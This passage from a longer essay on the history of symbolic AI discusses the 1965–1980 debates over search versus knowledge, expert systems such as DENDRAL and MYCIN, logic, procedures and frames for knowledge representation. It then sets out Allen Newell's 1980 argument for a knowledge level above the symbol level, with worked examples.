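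Newell and Simon also concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. If solutions were scattered at random, no method could do better than chance. An intelligent system finds some structure in the problem and uses it to avoid searching. Chess programs might search trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's skill to recognising familiar patterns on the board and knowing how to respond to them. They estimated that master-level play might require about 50,000 such patterns.

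A good description of a problem can make search unnecessary. One example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon admitted that they did not know how a program might discover this argument, and suggested that it might still have to search, but through possible descriptions instead of possible arrangements.

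Newell and Simon were less successful as forecasters. In their 1975 lecture, they called it an important research finding that brute-force search had become a much less promising route to good chess. Newell later wrote that by that year, highly successful chess programs were examining a million positions per move.

### DENDRAL and MYCIN

Newell and Simon named only two well-known programs that worked at an expert level, Arthur Samuel's draughts player and DENDRAL. DENDRAL became a leading example in support of the view that intelligence depends on knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started the project at Stanford in 1965. The program was designed to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the record an instrument makes when it breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass.

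DENDRAL began with the chemical formula, which gives the number of atoms of each kind. Lederberg had devised a method for listing every way of joining those atoms. The program could then predict the spectrum of each candidate and compare it with the measured one. This was difficult when a formula allowed many candidates. The formula of one of the project's test compounds, an amine with 20 carbon, 43 hydrogen and one nitrogen atom, allows 14,715,813 structures.

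Chemists knew that amines usually break next to the carbon atom attached to the nitrogen, so a strong peak at a particular mass reveals a good deal about what surrounds the nitrogen. With rules based on such facts, DENDRAL reduced the list to 1,284,792 structures. Data from a second instrument gave the number of methyl groups (carbon atoms carrying three hydrogens), which left a single structure. Feigenbaum concluded that an expert program's power comes mainly from its knowledge and much less from its method of inference. DENDRAL still generated and tested candidates, but chemical knowledge had ruled out nearly all of the possible structures in advance.

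MYCIN went further in this direction. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It held about 500 rules taken from specialists. One rule was, roughly, that if bacteria are in the blood without a known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*.

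MYCIN chained these rules backwards from the decision it had to make:

1. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it looked up every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity.
2. To use the *Bacteroides* rule, it had to find out whether each condition held. The type of infection became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules that could settle it.
3. When it reached something that no rule could settle, such as where the sample came from, it asked the doctor.

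The answers then passed back up the chain. If two rules supported the same organism with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. These numbers expressed how strongly specialists felt the evidence supported a conclusion, and were not ordinary probabilities.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind test on ten cases of meningitis. They collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the plans without knowing who had written them. MYCIN's plans were rated acceptable in 65% of the judgements. The faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each source received 80 judgements, so MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only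 two, 52 to 50. The test supports the claim that MYCIN did about as well as specialists, but it is weak evidence that MYCIN did better.

MYCIN never went into routine use, and its skill was narrow. In 1984 the AI researcher John McCarthy pointed out that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The patient would die of dehydration before the drug killed the bacteria. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs, but little about what happens to a sick person over time. A defender of the knowledge view could fairly reply that MYCIN lacked knowledge, and that more search would not have fixed the problem.

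### A change of paradigm?

In 1977, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that there had been "a shift in paradigm". Researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped to find a few powerful techniques that would work on any problem. But after ten years in which programs became hopelessly slow when they had to deal with a lot of facts, the main problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it.

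Goldstein and Papert took the contrast from Minsky and Papert, who in 1974 had separated a "power strategy" from a "knowledge strategy". The power strategy is to look for a general improvement, such as better search, better logical deduction or new kinds of computer, including parallel ones. The knowledge strategy is to look for better ways to express and use particular facts and skills. On this view, very clever people may be clever because they know more, including more about how to organise what they know, rather than because they have better general methods.

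For example, "John tickled the girl with the feather" and "John tickled the girl with the funny nose" have the same grammar. Even a five-year-old will usually take the feather as the thing John used and the nose as part of the girl, because feathers are good for tickling. Searching the possible grammatical structures faster would not help a program choose between them.

Goldstein and Papert counted almost everything as knowledge, including facts, analogies, plans, ways of finding mistakes and even general problem-solving methods. If a good search method is itself a piece of knowledge, the knowledge strategy is right by definition. Their case was stronger as advice about what to work on next than as a theory of intelligence.

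Newell, who had spent twenty years on the search side of the argument, doubted that the paradigm had changed. He agreed that research had expanded to include programs with a lot of specialised knowledge, but said that heuristic search kept appearing in them. When it did not, he said, the problems were very easy compared with the knowledge that the programmers had put in. That claim is difficult to test because he gave no separate measure of how easy a problem is.

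His better point was that an intelligent system searches in two ways. It searches the problem, where each step opens up several more and the possibilities can multiply out of control. It also searches its own memory for knowledge that might guide the next step. This second search need not grow out of control, because the system builds up its memory in advance and can arrange it for quick access. MYCIN searched its memory when it looked up the list, stored with each question, of rules that could answer it. It also did a small search of the problem when it followed the rules back from one goal to the next.

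Newell judged that by 1980 most of the field had accepted the need for both search and knowledge, which made the choice between them moot. This was right as an account of how programs worked, but it left open how much of each a system should have.

### Preparation and deliberation

Newell took up that question in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) described the book's purpose as showing that a single theory could cover the full range of human cognition, from quick reactions to learning and language. Part of the book treats knowledge and search as two ways to achieve the same performance. A system can prepare by storing answers ahead of time, or it can deliberate by working them out when it needs them. A driver, for example, can prepare by memorising the way home or deliberate by studying a map at the roadside.

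Newell pictured this as a graph, with the amount of stored knowledge on one axis and the number of situations a system examines on the other. Systems that perform equally well lie along a curve, because more of one can make up for less of the other. Human chess masters are at one end, with perhaps 50,000 stored patterns and about a hundred positions examined per move. Hitech, a chess machine that Hans Berliner's group built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, is at the other. It reached master strength with far less chess knowledge by examining about 175,000 positions a second, or more than 30 million in three minutes.

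The best balance between search and knowledge depends on how long each takes to use. A person needs a second or more to consider a new position but can recognise a familiar pattern almost at once, so spending years learning patterns is worthwhile. A chess machine can examine another position quickly, but each additional feature it checks leaves time for fewer positions because, as Marsland noted, a program's speed depends partly on how brief its evaluation is.

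A system can also move along the curve from deliberation toward preparation as it gains experience. Soar, the program Newell offered in the book as his example of a unified theory, stores the result as a new rule when it solves part of a problem by searching. The next time it is in the same situation, it can use the rule instead of searching again.

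## 1965–1980: logic, procedures and frames as ways to represent knowledge

In the late 1960s, many symbolic AI researchers favoured logic for representing knowledge in programs, because a new proof method seemed to offer a single way to reason about any subject. When the method fell short of their hopes, some turned to writing knowledge as procedures and others to large ready-made descriptions called frames. By 1980 they still had not agreed, and Newell tried to settle the dispute in his address.

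### One rule of proof

The Logic Theorist used a simple logic in which each letter stands for a whole statement. Expressing most knowledge requires first-order logic, which can state that something is true of every object or of at least one. Early provers for first-order logic replaced the variables with the names of particular objects, in one combination after another, and checked each batch of results for a contradiction. Alan Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) gives an example with only two statements for which such a prover would have to generate more than 10⁶⁰ terms before finding the contradiction.

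Robinson's own method, resolution, finds it in one step. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". If one clause contains an alternative and another contains its denial, the prover cancels the pair and joins what is left. For example, from "the bridge is open or the tunnel is open" and "the bridge is not open or the road is jammed", it derives "the tunnel is open or the road is jammed", which must be true whether or not the bridge is open. When the clauses contain variables, a procedure called unification finds the most general replacement for them that makes the two alternatives match, so the prover never has to try every object by name.

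To prove something, the prover assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. Cordell Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, showed how this could answer questions. Suppose that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, and somebody asks who is an animal. The proof starts from three clauses:

| Clause | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. Smith is a man | Fact |
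| 2. x is not a man, or x is an animal | Fact |
| 3. y is not an animal | Assumption that nothing is an animal |
| 4. x is not a man | Clauses 2 and 3, with x in place of y |
| 5. Contradiction | Clauses 1 and 4, with Smith in place of x |

The assumption in clause 3 must be false, so something is an animal. Green's program also recorded the replacements. Because y became x and x became Smith, it could answer "Smith" as well as "yes".

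Robinson proved that resolution, with no other inference rule, will eventually derive a contradiction from any contradictory set of clauses. He also warned that a program that resolved everything with everything would be very inefficient and might never stop. Given that 0 is a number and that the successor of every number is a number, it would deduce that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and so on.

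### Why the reasoning engine stalled

Green's program, QA3, made logic look promising. Bertram Raphael's earlier question-answering program, SIR, needed a new subroutine for each new relation, and usually other changes to the program as well. With QA3, a user only had to add statements. QA3 answered nearly all of SIR's questions and all 23 in another researcher's test set, including 16 that a well-regarded rival had failed to answer. It also solved the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and the Stanford Research Institute used it in its robot. Newell recalled that many people thought AI now had a general-purpose reasoning engine, and that doing logic well was a foundation of all intelligent action.

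He said it was clear within about five years that the engine could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle other problems such as planning for robots. Green had already seen signs of this. QA3 took 74 seconds to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas by moving a box, and too many possibly relevant facts "inundated" it. Green blamed much of the slowness on his computer and was moving the program to a faster one.

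A faster computer could have helped only briefly. A prover that starts with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs to try. If one pair in ten can be resolved, the first round adds 495 clauses and the second adds about 17,000 more, most of them irrelevant to the question.

Programmers could slow this growth, for example by requiring every step to use the question or something already derived from it, or by preferring short clauses. But these strategies depended on a clause's length and ancestry, not its subject. In his 1983 history, Newell identified the same two faults. The prover treated all its statements alike, whatever they meant, and nobody seemed to have a way to tell it how to solve a problem. A user could state that the tunnel was open, but could not easily add that it was worth checking for closures before planning a route. QA3's users did change its strategies, but to make radical changes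 they had to rewrite parts of the program in LISP.

### Knowledge as procedures

The reaction's slogan was "uniform procedures will not work". Its leading example was PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT for proving theorems and keeping track of a robot's surroundings (Hewitt, *PLANNER*, 1969). PLANNER could still make deductions, but Hewitt put them under the program's control to make the language efficient.

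The statement "A implies B" can be read declaratively, as a fact about A and B, or procedurally, as an instruction such as "to establish B, try to establish A" or "whenever you learn A, record B". A programmer who chooses one of these instructions decides how the program will use the fact, which a resolution prover would have to find by trial and error.

Suppose a robot has to get block A onto block B. A PLANNER programmer could write a procedure that puts x on y by clearing the top of x, clearing the top of y, and then moving x. The order of the steps is part of the knowledge. The main program sets the goal, "A is on B", rather than calling the procedure by name, and PLANNER looks for any procedure whose stated purpose fits that pattern, as Hewitt explained in *Description and Theoretical Analysis (Using Schemata) of Planner* (1972). If a choice leads to failure, PLANNER backtracks, returning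 to an earlier state and trying the next option.

Backtracking soon drew the kind of complaint its users had made about resolution. Gerald Sussman and Drew McDermott, also at MIT, argued in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* (1972) that it encouraged inefficient programs and hid from programmers what was going on. For instance, if the robot fails to lift A because its gripper is broken, a backtracking program may try every other way of clearing B before it gives up. Sussman and McDermott's language, CONNIVER, did not impose automatic backtracking. Meanwhile, Green and a colleague had begun designing QA4, a successor to QA3 with a language for describing strategies. The finished QA4 solved problems using PLANNER's approach instead of resolution.

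A procedure, like a driver's list of turns, suits the use its author had in mind. The statement that the tunnel joins the office side to the home side can help a program plan a route or determine what a flood would cut off, if another part of the program can work out how to use it.

Newell thought that both sides of the dispute had "irremediable flaws", because all computation needs both kinds of representation. Stored statements have no effect until a procedure reads them, and a procedure needs something to work on. The programs support his view, since QA3 contained procedures for choosing clauses and PLANNER kept a store of assertions. The useful question was therefore how much of a program's knowledge to put in each form, and no slogan could settle that for every task. Newell called the dispute the closest thing to a public controversy in AI's short history, and wrote that it settled little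 but reduced work on theorem proving to a trickle.

### Frames

Resolution had also encouraged researchers to store knowledge in very small pieces. Each clause is a single assertion, and a prover's whole knowledge is a long list of them. In a paper that circulated widely before it came out in 1975, Marvin Minsky proposed a larger unit, the frame, which collects what a program usually needs to know about one kind of object or situation. A frame has labelled slots, and many of them hold defaults, which are values to assume in the absence of better information:

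| Slot | BIRD frame | PENGUIN frame |
|---|---|---|
| Is a kind of | Animal | Bird |
| Covering | Feathers | Taken from BIRD |
| Can fly | Yes, by default | No |

A program that is told Polly is a bird will assume that Polly can fly and has feathers. If it is then told that Polly is a penguin, it drops the assumption about flying but keeps the one about feathers.

Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly. If every bird flies, penguins are birds and penguins do not fly, the existence of a single penguin creates a contradiction, and a resolution prover can prove anything from a contradiction. Writing the exceptions into the rule ("every bird flies unless it is a penguin, is an ostrich or has a broken wing") avoids this, but the program must then rule out each exception before it can conclude that a bird named Polly flies. QA3 had met the same problem. The few SIR questions it missed were those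 for which SIR used a special rule about exceptions.

Minsky's paper on frames contained no working system, and Newell described it as entirely speculative, yet by 1980 much of the research on representation used frames. This popularity is weak evidence for Minsky's theory. In *The Future of Knowledge Representation* (1990), Ronald Brachman judged that most frame systems did not really address the theory's key insights.

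### Hayes's defence of logic

By the mid-1970s many researchers had concluded that logic was bad for AI. Patrick Hayes replied in 1977 with *In Defence of Logic*, arguing chiefly that logic is not a theorem prover. A logic determines what statements mean and which conclusions follow from them, but not which conclusions a program should draw or in what order. The failure of uniform resolution was therefore a failure of one way of carrying out inference. According to Brachman, Hayes accepted the procedural side's arguments as conclusive but found serious misunderstandings about representation in the debate.

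Hayes also asked what the alternatives to logic meant. Suppose the BIRD frame has a slot for colour, filled with "brown". This could mean that all birds are brown, that a typical bird is brown, or only that some birds are. To write the statement in logic, the designer has to choose one of these meanings. If the designer of the frame never says which is meant, the only way to find out is to see what the program does with the slot, and another program may do something else.

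A distinction that Hayes had drawn with John McCarthy in 1969 helps to explain why the two sides failed to address each other's arguments. A representation is epistemologically adequate if people can use it to express the facts they actually have about the world, and heuristically adequate if it can also express the reasoning that leads to a solution. First-order logic was good at expressing the facts of many subjects, though less so for rules with exceptions. Resolution provers were poor at expressing the reasoning, because advice about how to proceed had no natural place among the clauses. PLANNER's procedures were meant to make that reasoning expressible.

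McCarthy and his followers thought that researchers could study epistemological adequacy separately, by working out what a program needs to know before worrying about how it will find its answers. This approach risks producing a description that no program can use in a reasonable time. Newell found little open controversy about this division of labour, but noted that very few people had chosen to work on the epistemological side. That changed in the 1980s, and in 1990 Brachman reported that the field had "warmly embraced" classical logic, somewhat to the detriment of experiments with working programs.

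### The checkerboard and the homunculus

In 1980, Newell used the domino puzzle from his and Simon's 1975 lecture to show what was wrong with the way his colleagues talked about representation. The puzzle is the last of three problems about covering a chessboard with dominoes, each of which covers two squares. A whole board is easy to cover with 32 dominoes, since four fit along each row. A board with one corner missing cannot be covered, because it has an odd number of squares, 63. With two opposite corners missing, 62 squares remain, the right number for 31 dominoes, so counting squares does not rule out a solution.

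Counting the colours shows that dominoes cannot cover the remaining squares, as the lecture had explained, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. A program that starts from those two numbers needs almost no search.

A person had to think of the colours, though, and by 1980 there was still no reasonable way to give a program the task of finding such a representation itself. Many in AI concluded that representation was the real issue, and that inventing a good one must require some new kind of intelligence.

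Newell partly accepted this, but he objected to treating representation as a homunculus, a little person inside the machine who does the real thinking. If all the intelligence lies in choosing the representation, we still need to explain how that choice is made. The puzzle also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a chessboard is already coloured, whereas on a plain grid a person would have to invent the colours.

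### The survey of 1980

In 1978 Brachman, then at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and Brian Smith of MIT planned a special issue on knowledge representation for the newsletter of SIGART, a society of AI researchers. They found that they did not have a clear understanding of the field themselves, so that November they sent out a questionnaire asking researchers what they thought knowledge representation was. *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?* (Smith, 1978) includes the questionnaire, which took an hour or two just to read.

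The first part moved from practical questions about each group's system to the foundations of the subject. The second part listed nine bold hypotheses for the groups to react to. One of the more practical questions was how the system would fill the thesis slot in a frame for a scientific paper if the thesis was that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. A description of dinosaurs would not be enough, because the slot needs a whole proposition. A more basic question was whether the data structures or the running program do the representing, and whether they represent the world, a person's thinking about it, the language people use, or knowledge itself.

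About eighty replies came in, typically some ten single-spaced pages long, and many were written on behalf of entire projects. Brachman and Smith, in *Special issue on knowledge representation* (1980), said the replies showed an "astounding range and variety of opinions". One respondent wrote that "standard practice in the representation of knowledge is the scandal of AI". Newell called the issue as a whole "a veritable jungle". He found no consensus on any question of substance, and he could not find a few underlying issues that would sort the respondents into camps.

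The questionnaire probably made the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The editors invited people to reject questions that did not suit them and wanted answers as wide-ranging as possible. Smith had also conceded in advance that no survey could prove a subject had no structure. But the editors had expected to find some coherence, and had hoped for either a shared view or several distinct ones. Most groups were also building systems that nobody else used, as Brachman later recalled, so they had little practical need to agree.

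Newell did not think this diversity was a scandal or a crisis, since sciences often go through such periods. He was struck that the arguments about logic, the checkerboard and the survey were nearly all about representation and had very little to do with what knowledge is.

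## 1980: Newell's argument for a level above the program

In 1980, Newell argued that knowledge belongs to its own level of description, directly above the program. He expected this to sound familiar, since AI researchers already explained their programs' behaviour by what the programs knew. His new claim was that such explanations describe a level in the strict sense used by computer engineers, so he began by explaining that sense.

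### What makes a level

Newell and Gordon Bell, who designed computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, had set out the idea in a 1971 textbook. *Seven Views of Computer Systems* (Bell, 1978) quotes their account at length. A system at any level consists of components with known properties and some permitted ways of joining them, and its behaviour follows from these. Bell and Newell modelled this account on the theory of electrical circuits. An engineer who connects two 100-ohm resistors end to end across a 10-volt battery can calculate that the current will be 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 amps without knowing what the resistors are made of.

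In the address, Newell described each level as having a medium, which the system processes, and components that process it. Laws of composition determine how components can form systems, and laws of behaviour determine what a system does, given its components and structure. He illustrated this with the symbol level and the register-transfer level just below it, which is the upper part of the logic level. A register holds a row of bits, and at the register-transfer level the machine moves these rows between registers and combines them on the way.

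| Aspect | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
|---|---|---|
| System | Digital system | Computer |
| Medium | Rows of bits | Symbols and expressions |
| Components | Registers and functional units | Memories and operations |
| Laws of composition | Paths between registers | Designation and association |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Carrying out instructions in sequence |

Suppose the program in the dashboard box checks whether the bridge is on a list of closed places. At the symbol level, it fetches an entry from the list, compares it with BRIDGE and finds that they match. At the register-transfer level, BRIDGE is a row of bits, say 0110. One register holds these bits and another holds the bits of the entry. A functional unit computes the exclusive-or of each pair of bits, which is 1 if the two differ. The entry is also 0110, so the result is 0000 and the symbols match.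 If the entry had been TUNNEL, with the bits 0111, the result would have been 0001.

Newell held that every level has two kinds of definition, one in its own terms and one in terms of the level below. For example, a programmer's manual explains what "compare" does without mentioning registers, while a hardware designer can define it as an exclusive-or of two registers. Newell considered neither definition more fundamental, but they have to agree. If the hardware gave 0000 for 0110 and 0111, programs would no longer run as the manual describes.

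The lower level can vary as long as this agreement holds. Most digital machines use electrical circuits, but Newell noted that some use fluidic circuits, in which streams of fluid replace electric currents.

In *Levels and Abstractions*, a chapter of a later textbook, Bell, Newell and Daniel Siewiorek required each level to have a distinct language for its components, their combinations and their behaviour. A system therefore does not reach a new level just by getting bigger. A program whose subroutines call other subroutines stays on one level, because the same programming language describes all of it.

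Newell also listed four features that he thought all the familiar levels shared:

- A complete description of a system at that level, together with its starting state and inputs, determines what it will do.
- The behaviour of the whole results from components that each process only what reaches their own inputs.
- Systems differ in behaviour because people can put a few types of component together in many ways.
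- The medium consists of passive states of matter, which stay as they are until a component changes them.

He called these features obvious, but they matter because the knowledge level has none of them.

### Why Newell thought levels were real

In 1971 Bell and Newell wrote that levels exist "in the system analyst's way of describing" a machine. But by 1980 Newell argued that levels reflect the nature of the physical world and are "not just a point of view".

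Newell's argument depends on a contrast with ordinary abstraction. A person can ignore everything about any object except its mass, because every object has a mass, but cannot treat every circuit as a logic circuit.

If an amplifier doubles its input voltage and an observer labels voltages below 1.4 volts 0 and those above it 1, no logical law gives the output bit from the input bit. An input of 0.5 volts gives an output of 1.0, so a 0 produces a 0, but an input of 0.9 volts gives an output of 1.8, so a 0 produces a 1. A logic gate does have such a law, because engineers design it so that small differences in voltage do not affect the result. According to *Computer Engineering*, a book that uses the same hierarchy, the logic level is where digital technology diverges from the rest of electrical engineering.

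A system can also have a register-transfer level without a symbol level. A simple digital watch, for example, holds the time in registers and adds to it every second, but it has no expressions that it could interpret as instructions. Basden (2001) suggested in *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years* that the computer in a car engine probably has no knowledge level and may have no symbol level either.

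In the 1981 report of the address, Newell stated this as a general rule: each level is a specialisation of the systems describable at the next lower level. The version in *AI Magazine* omits the word "lower", which makes the rule hard to follow.

Newell added that levels come with technologies for building systems. Engineers can build a logic circuit from its specification by routine methods, and they can estimate the cost and time. But they can't create a new level between two existing ones just by thinking of it, because, as he put it, "Nature has a say in whether a technology can exist."

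This is a good argument that having a logic level is a fact about a machine, since an observer cannot give the amplifier one by looking at it differently. It is weaker against the 1971 view, because a level could be a way of describing things that works for some machines and fails for others. Newell did not explain why he had changed his mind, and the older wording appears again in *Levels and Abstractions*, which lists him as an author. Still, the reality of levels mattered to him. Basden quotes a late complaint by Newell that nobody had "taken seriously – or even been intrigued with" his proposition that the knowledge level was not an invention.

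### The knowledge level hypothesis

Newell regarded levels as part of nature, so he presented the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis, which could be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew". He proposed that a distinct computer systems level exists immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its law of behaviour. In his view, engineers had treated these two levels as a single program level.

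The dashboard box that knows the bridge is closed fits his scheme like this:

| Aspect | Knowledge level | The dashboard box |
|---|---|---|
| System | An agent | The box |
| Medium | Knowledge | The bridge is closed, and the tunnel leads home |
| Components | Goals, actions and a body | Getting the passenger home; showing BRIDGE or TUNNEL; the screen |
| Laws of composition | None | None |
| Law of behaviour | The principle of rationality | It shows TUNNEL because it knows that the tunnel leads home |

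The body is whatever the agent uses to act on its surroundings. It can be as complicated as a human body, but the knowledge-level description includes only what the agent can do with it. A goal is a piece of knowledge about a state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about. The agent's knowledge has no size limit or structure, and the agent never loses any of it. Newell avoided the word "memory" because a memory has a capacity and a way of storing things.

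Under Newell's principle of rationality, an agent selects any action that it knows will lead to one of its goals. Newell used "select" to mean putting an action in a set of candidates, from which the agent then takes one. The principle predicts only that the agent will take one of the candidates, so the exact action is predictable only when one candidate is left.

Two auxiliary rules cover simple cases in which an agent has several actions or several goals. The rule of equipotence is that if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both. The rule of joint satisfaction is that an agent with two goals keeps only the actions selected for both, which is the intersection of the two sets. With S(G) for the set of actions that the agent knows will lead to goal G, the agent's candidates for goals G₁ and G₂ are

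S(G₁) ∩ S(G₂)

and further goals add further sets to the intersection.

Unlike many principles in physics, these do not involve finding the best action. An agent that knows a quick way home and a slow one selects both, unless saving time is also one of its goals.

### Bus, walk or taxi

One wet evening, the woman who works across the river has left her car at home. She can take a bus for $2, take a taxi for $20, or walk. She wants to get home, spend less than $5 and stay dry.

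| Goal | Actions selected | Actions selected without the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Get home | Bus, walk, taxi | Walk, taxi |
| Spend less than $5 | Bus, walk | Walk |
| Stay dry | Bus, taxi | Taxi |
| **All three** | **Bus** | **None** |

By equipotence, all three actions are candidates for getting home. Joint satisfaction then leaves one:

{bus, walk, taxi} ∩ {bus, walk} ∩ {bus, taxi} = {bus}

An observer can therefore predict that she will take the bus, but the prediction depends on what she knows. If the drivers are on strike and she has not heard about it, she still chooses the bus and goes to the stop, although she cannot carry out the action.

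Once she learns of the strike, the bus disappears from every set:

{walk, taxi} ∩ {walk} ∩ {taxi} = ∅

She can save money or stay dry, but not both, and the two rules do not determine which she will do. Newell suggested adding preferences between goals. If she cares more about staying dry than saving money, she takes the taxi. He meant preferences that do not rest on any knowledge of how the two goals serve some larger one.

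Uncertainty requires more rules still. Newell mentioned calculating expected values and minimising the maximum loss, two methods from decision theory that can give opposite answers. Suppose she hears that there is an even chance of a bus. If she waits and one comes, the journey costs her $2. If none comes, she gets soaked, which she dislikes as much as losing $10, and has to pay $20 for a taxi anyway. Her expected loss from waiting is

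½ × $2 + ½ × $30 = $16

which is less than the $20 for an immediate taxi, so on expected value she should wait. But waiting could cost her as much as $30, so to minimise her maximum loss she should take the taxi at once. Somebody who wants to predict what she does needs another rule for choosing between the methods.

### The lady or the tiger

Newell said that economists and decision theorists had already tried adding rules in this way, and that it had not led to a principle that always determines the action. He thought no such principle existed. An agent may lack the knowledge to choose an action, but he held that in some cases no amount of knowledge would be enough.

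His example was "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a short story by Frank Stockton. A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and puts the man on trial in an arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out which door is which, and also that the woman is her chief rival. She signals to her lover, and he goes straight to the door she has chosen. Stockton ends by asking the reader which one came out.

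The princess knows everything relevant. She wants her lover to live and does not want him to marry her rival, but neither door gives her both, so the intersection is empty, as it was for the commuter after the strike. Newell argued that the dilemma "belongs to the princess", not to the scientist who describes her. Her goals need not be compatible, and she may have no higher principle for choosing between them. She did choose, but it may be impossible to give a knowledge-level description of how.

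A sceptic could object that Stockton left out part of what the princess wants. If he had told us that she would rather see her lover dead than married to the other woman, we could predict that she would send him to the tiger. Nothing in the story rules this out, so it illustrates Newell's claim without proving it. Newell's claim requires only that she might have had no settled preference before she had to choose.

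Decision theory has a standard way to avoid such gaps. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest number, or the highest average if the outcome is uncertain. If the princess gives the tiger 7 and the lady 5, she chooses the tiger. Newell acknowledged in a footnote that such systems appear to have the right property, but he rejected them, writing that this approach "actually abandons the enterprise". In his view, they assign the agent a complete set of preferences that directly fixes every choice in every situation, instead of connecting actions to goals through knowledge of the world.

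Newell's complaint is fair when the observer takes the numbers from the choice they are supposed to explain. If we give the tiger 7 because the princess chose the tiger, we have only described her choice again. But the numbers can also come from other occasions, and then the complaint is less fair. An observer who has seen the commuter pay up to $10 to avoid a soaking can use that figure to predict what she will do on another wet evening, and the prediction still depends on what she knows about the fares and the weather. Newell wrote that he had no room for an adequate critical account of decision theory, and his footnote does not deal with this case.

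### Four exceptions

Newell listed the features that levels have in common. The knowledge level lacks some of them, and he called these differences "surprises".

At the knowledge level, an agent has no internal structure worth describing. Every agent has goals, actions, a body and some knowledge, all of which bear directly on what it does. An engineer can make an adder, a counter or a clock by wiring the same few types of logic gate differently, but an agent's parts can't be rearranged to make a different agent. Two agents with the same body behave differently only because they know or want different things.

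The law of behaviour is also global. A logic gate responds only to the signals at its own inputs, and a computer's behaviour builds up from millions of such local events. The principle of rationality connects everything the agent knows and wants with everything it can do, without specifying a mechanism. Newell compared it with Fermat's principle in optics, by which light travels between two points along the path that takes the least time. When light passes from air into water, this global principle predicts the same bend as the local law for what happens at the surface. A system can therefore follow a global law and still have an ordinary mechanism.

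A knowledge-level description often fails to determine what the agent will do, as with the princess. Newell called the level "radically incomplete", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may have no knowledge-level description. To explain them, an observer has to go down to the symbol level. People therefore mix the two levels all the time when they predict one another's behaviour, whereas a programmer can normally ignore the circuits. For instance, they may assume that a friend knows an address but may have forgotten it, even though a pure knowledge-level description cannot include forgetting.

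Finally, the medium has no physical form of its own. An engineer can point to the register that holds a row of bits or the memory cells that hold an expression, but not to an agent's knowledge, because Newell defined knowledge as depending on both the stored expressions and the processes that use them.

### Is it still a level?

The knowledge level lacks all four features common to the other levels, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is a "level" in the same sense. Newell thought that the exceptions "stretch the notion of system level somewhat, but will not break it". He pointed out that engineers already worked with imperfect levels at both ends of the hierarchy. The configuration level, at the top, also lacks a complete set of laws of behaviour. It describes a computer as processors, memories and the connections between them, with data flowing through. Bell and Newell had compared this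 to a chemical engineer's view of an oil refinery.

This precedent gives Newell less support than he needed. In the same passage he wrote that the configuration level is closer to a pure abstraction than to a true system level, partly because it is incomplete, and a critic could say the same of the knowledge level. His account also implies a fifth exception that he did not count. The familiar levels have technologies, but in 1980 nobody could take a knowledge-level specification, such as "knows medicine and wants the patient to recover", and build the agent by routine methods. Newell hoped his theory might lead to a technology for generating rational systems, but admitted this was "still mostly hope".

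His better defence is the argument about the amplifier, if it also works for knowledge. For the knowledge level to be real in his sense, some systems must lack it. Yet an observer could say that even a stone wants to stay where it is and knows that doing nothing will achieve this. If observers may invent whatever goals fit the behaviour, everything has a knowledge level, and the level becomes an optional way of looking at things, much as it was for the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newell therefore had a second reason to reject made-to-order preferences, since the description must be capable of failing, though he did not connect the two points. But he gave no rule for which goals an observer may assign, so the boundary of the knowledge level is much less clear than that of the logic level.

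When the description does fail, it is also less clear what to blame. According to *The Computer Space*, another part of the later textbook, computer designers intend each level to account perfectly for the behaviour that matters. If a stray electrical pulse changes a bit, they blame the machine and not the description. When a description of a natural system fails, scientists blame the description. Newell treated the princess as scientists would, as a case that his description did not cover. But he also said that knowledge specifies what a program's symbol structures should be able to do. On that view, the dashboard box's program is faulty if the box runs out of time and shows BRIDGE.

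Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, connected the two views. They used "architecture" to mean the fixed mechanisms that allow a mind or a computer to process symbols. They argued that if a person's architecture worked perfectly, it would have no visible effect, and the person's goals, knowledge and task would be enough to explain what they did. In practice, its effects appear in slow responses, memory errors, slips of the tongue and failures of reasoning, and they thought that much of psychology consists of studying these. So a person has a knowledge level only to the extent that the architecture succeeds in putting knowledge to use.

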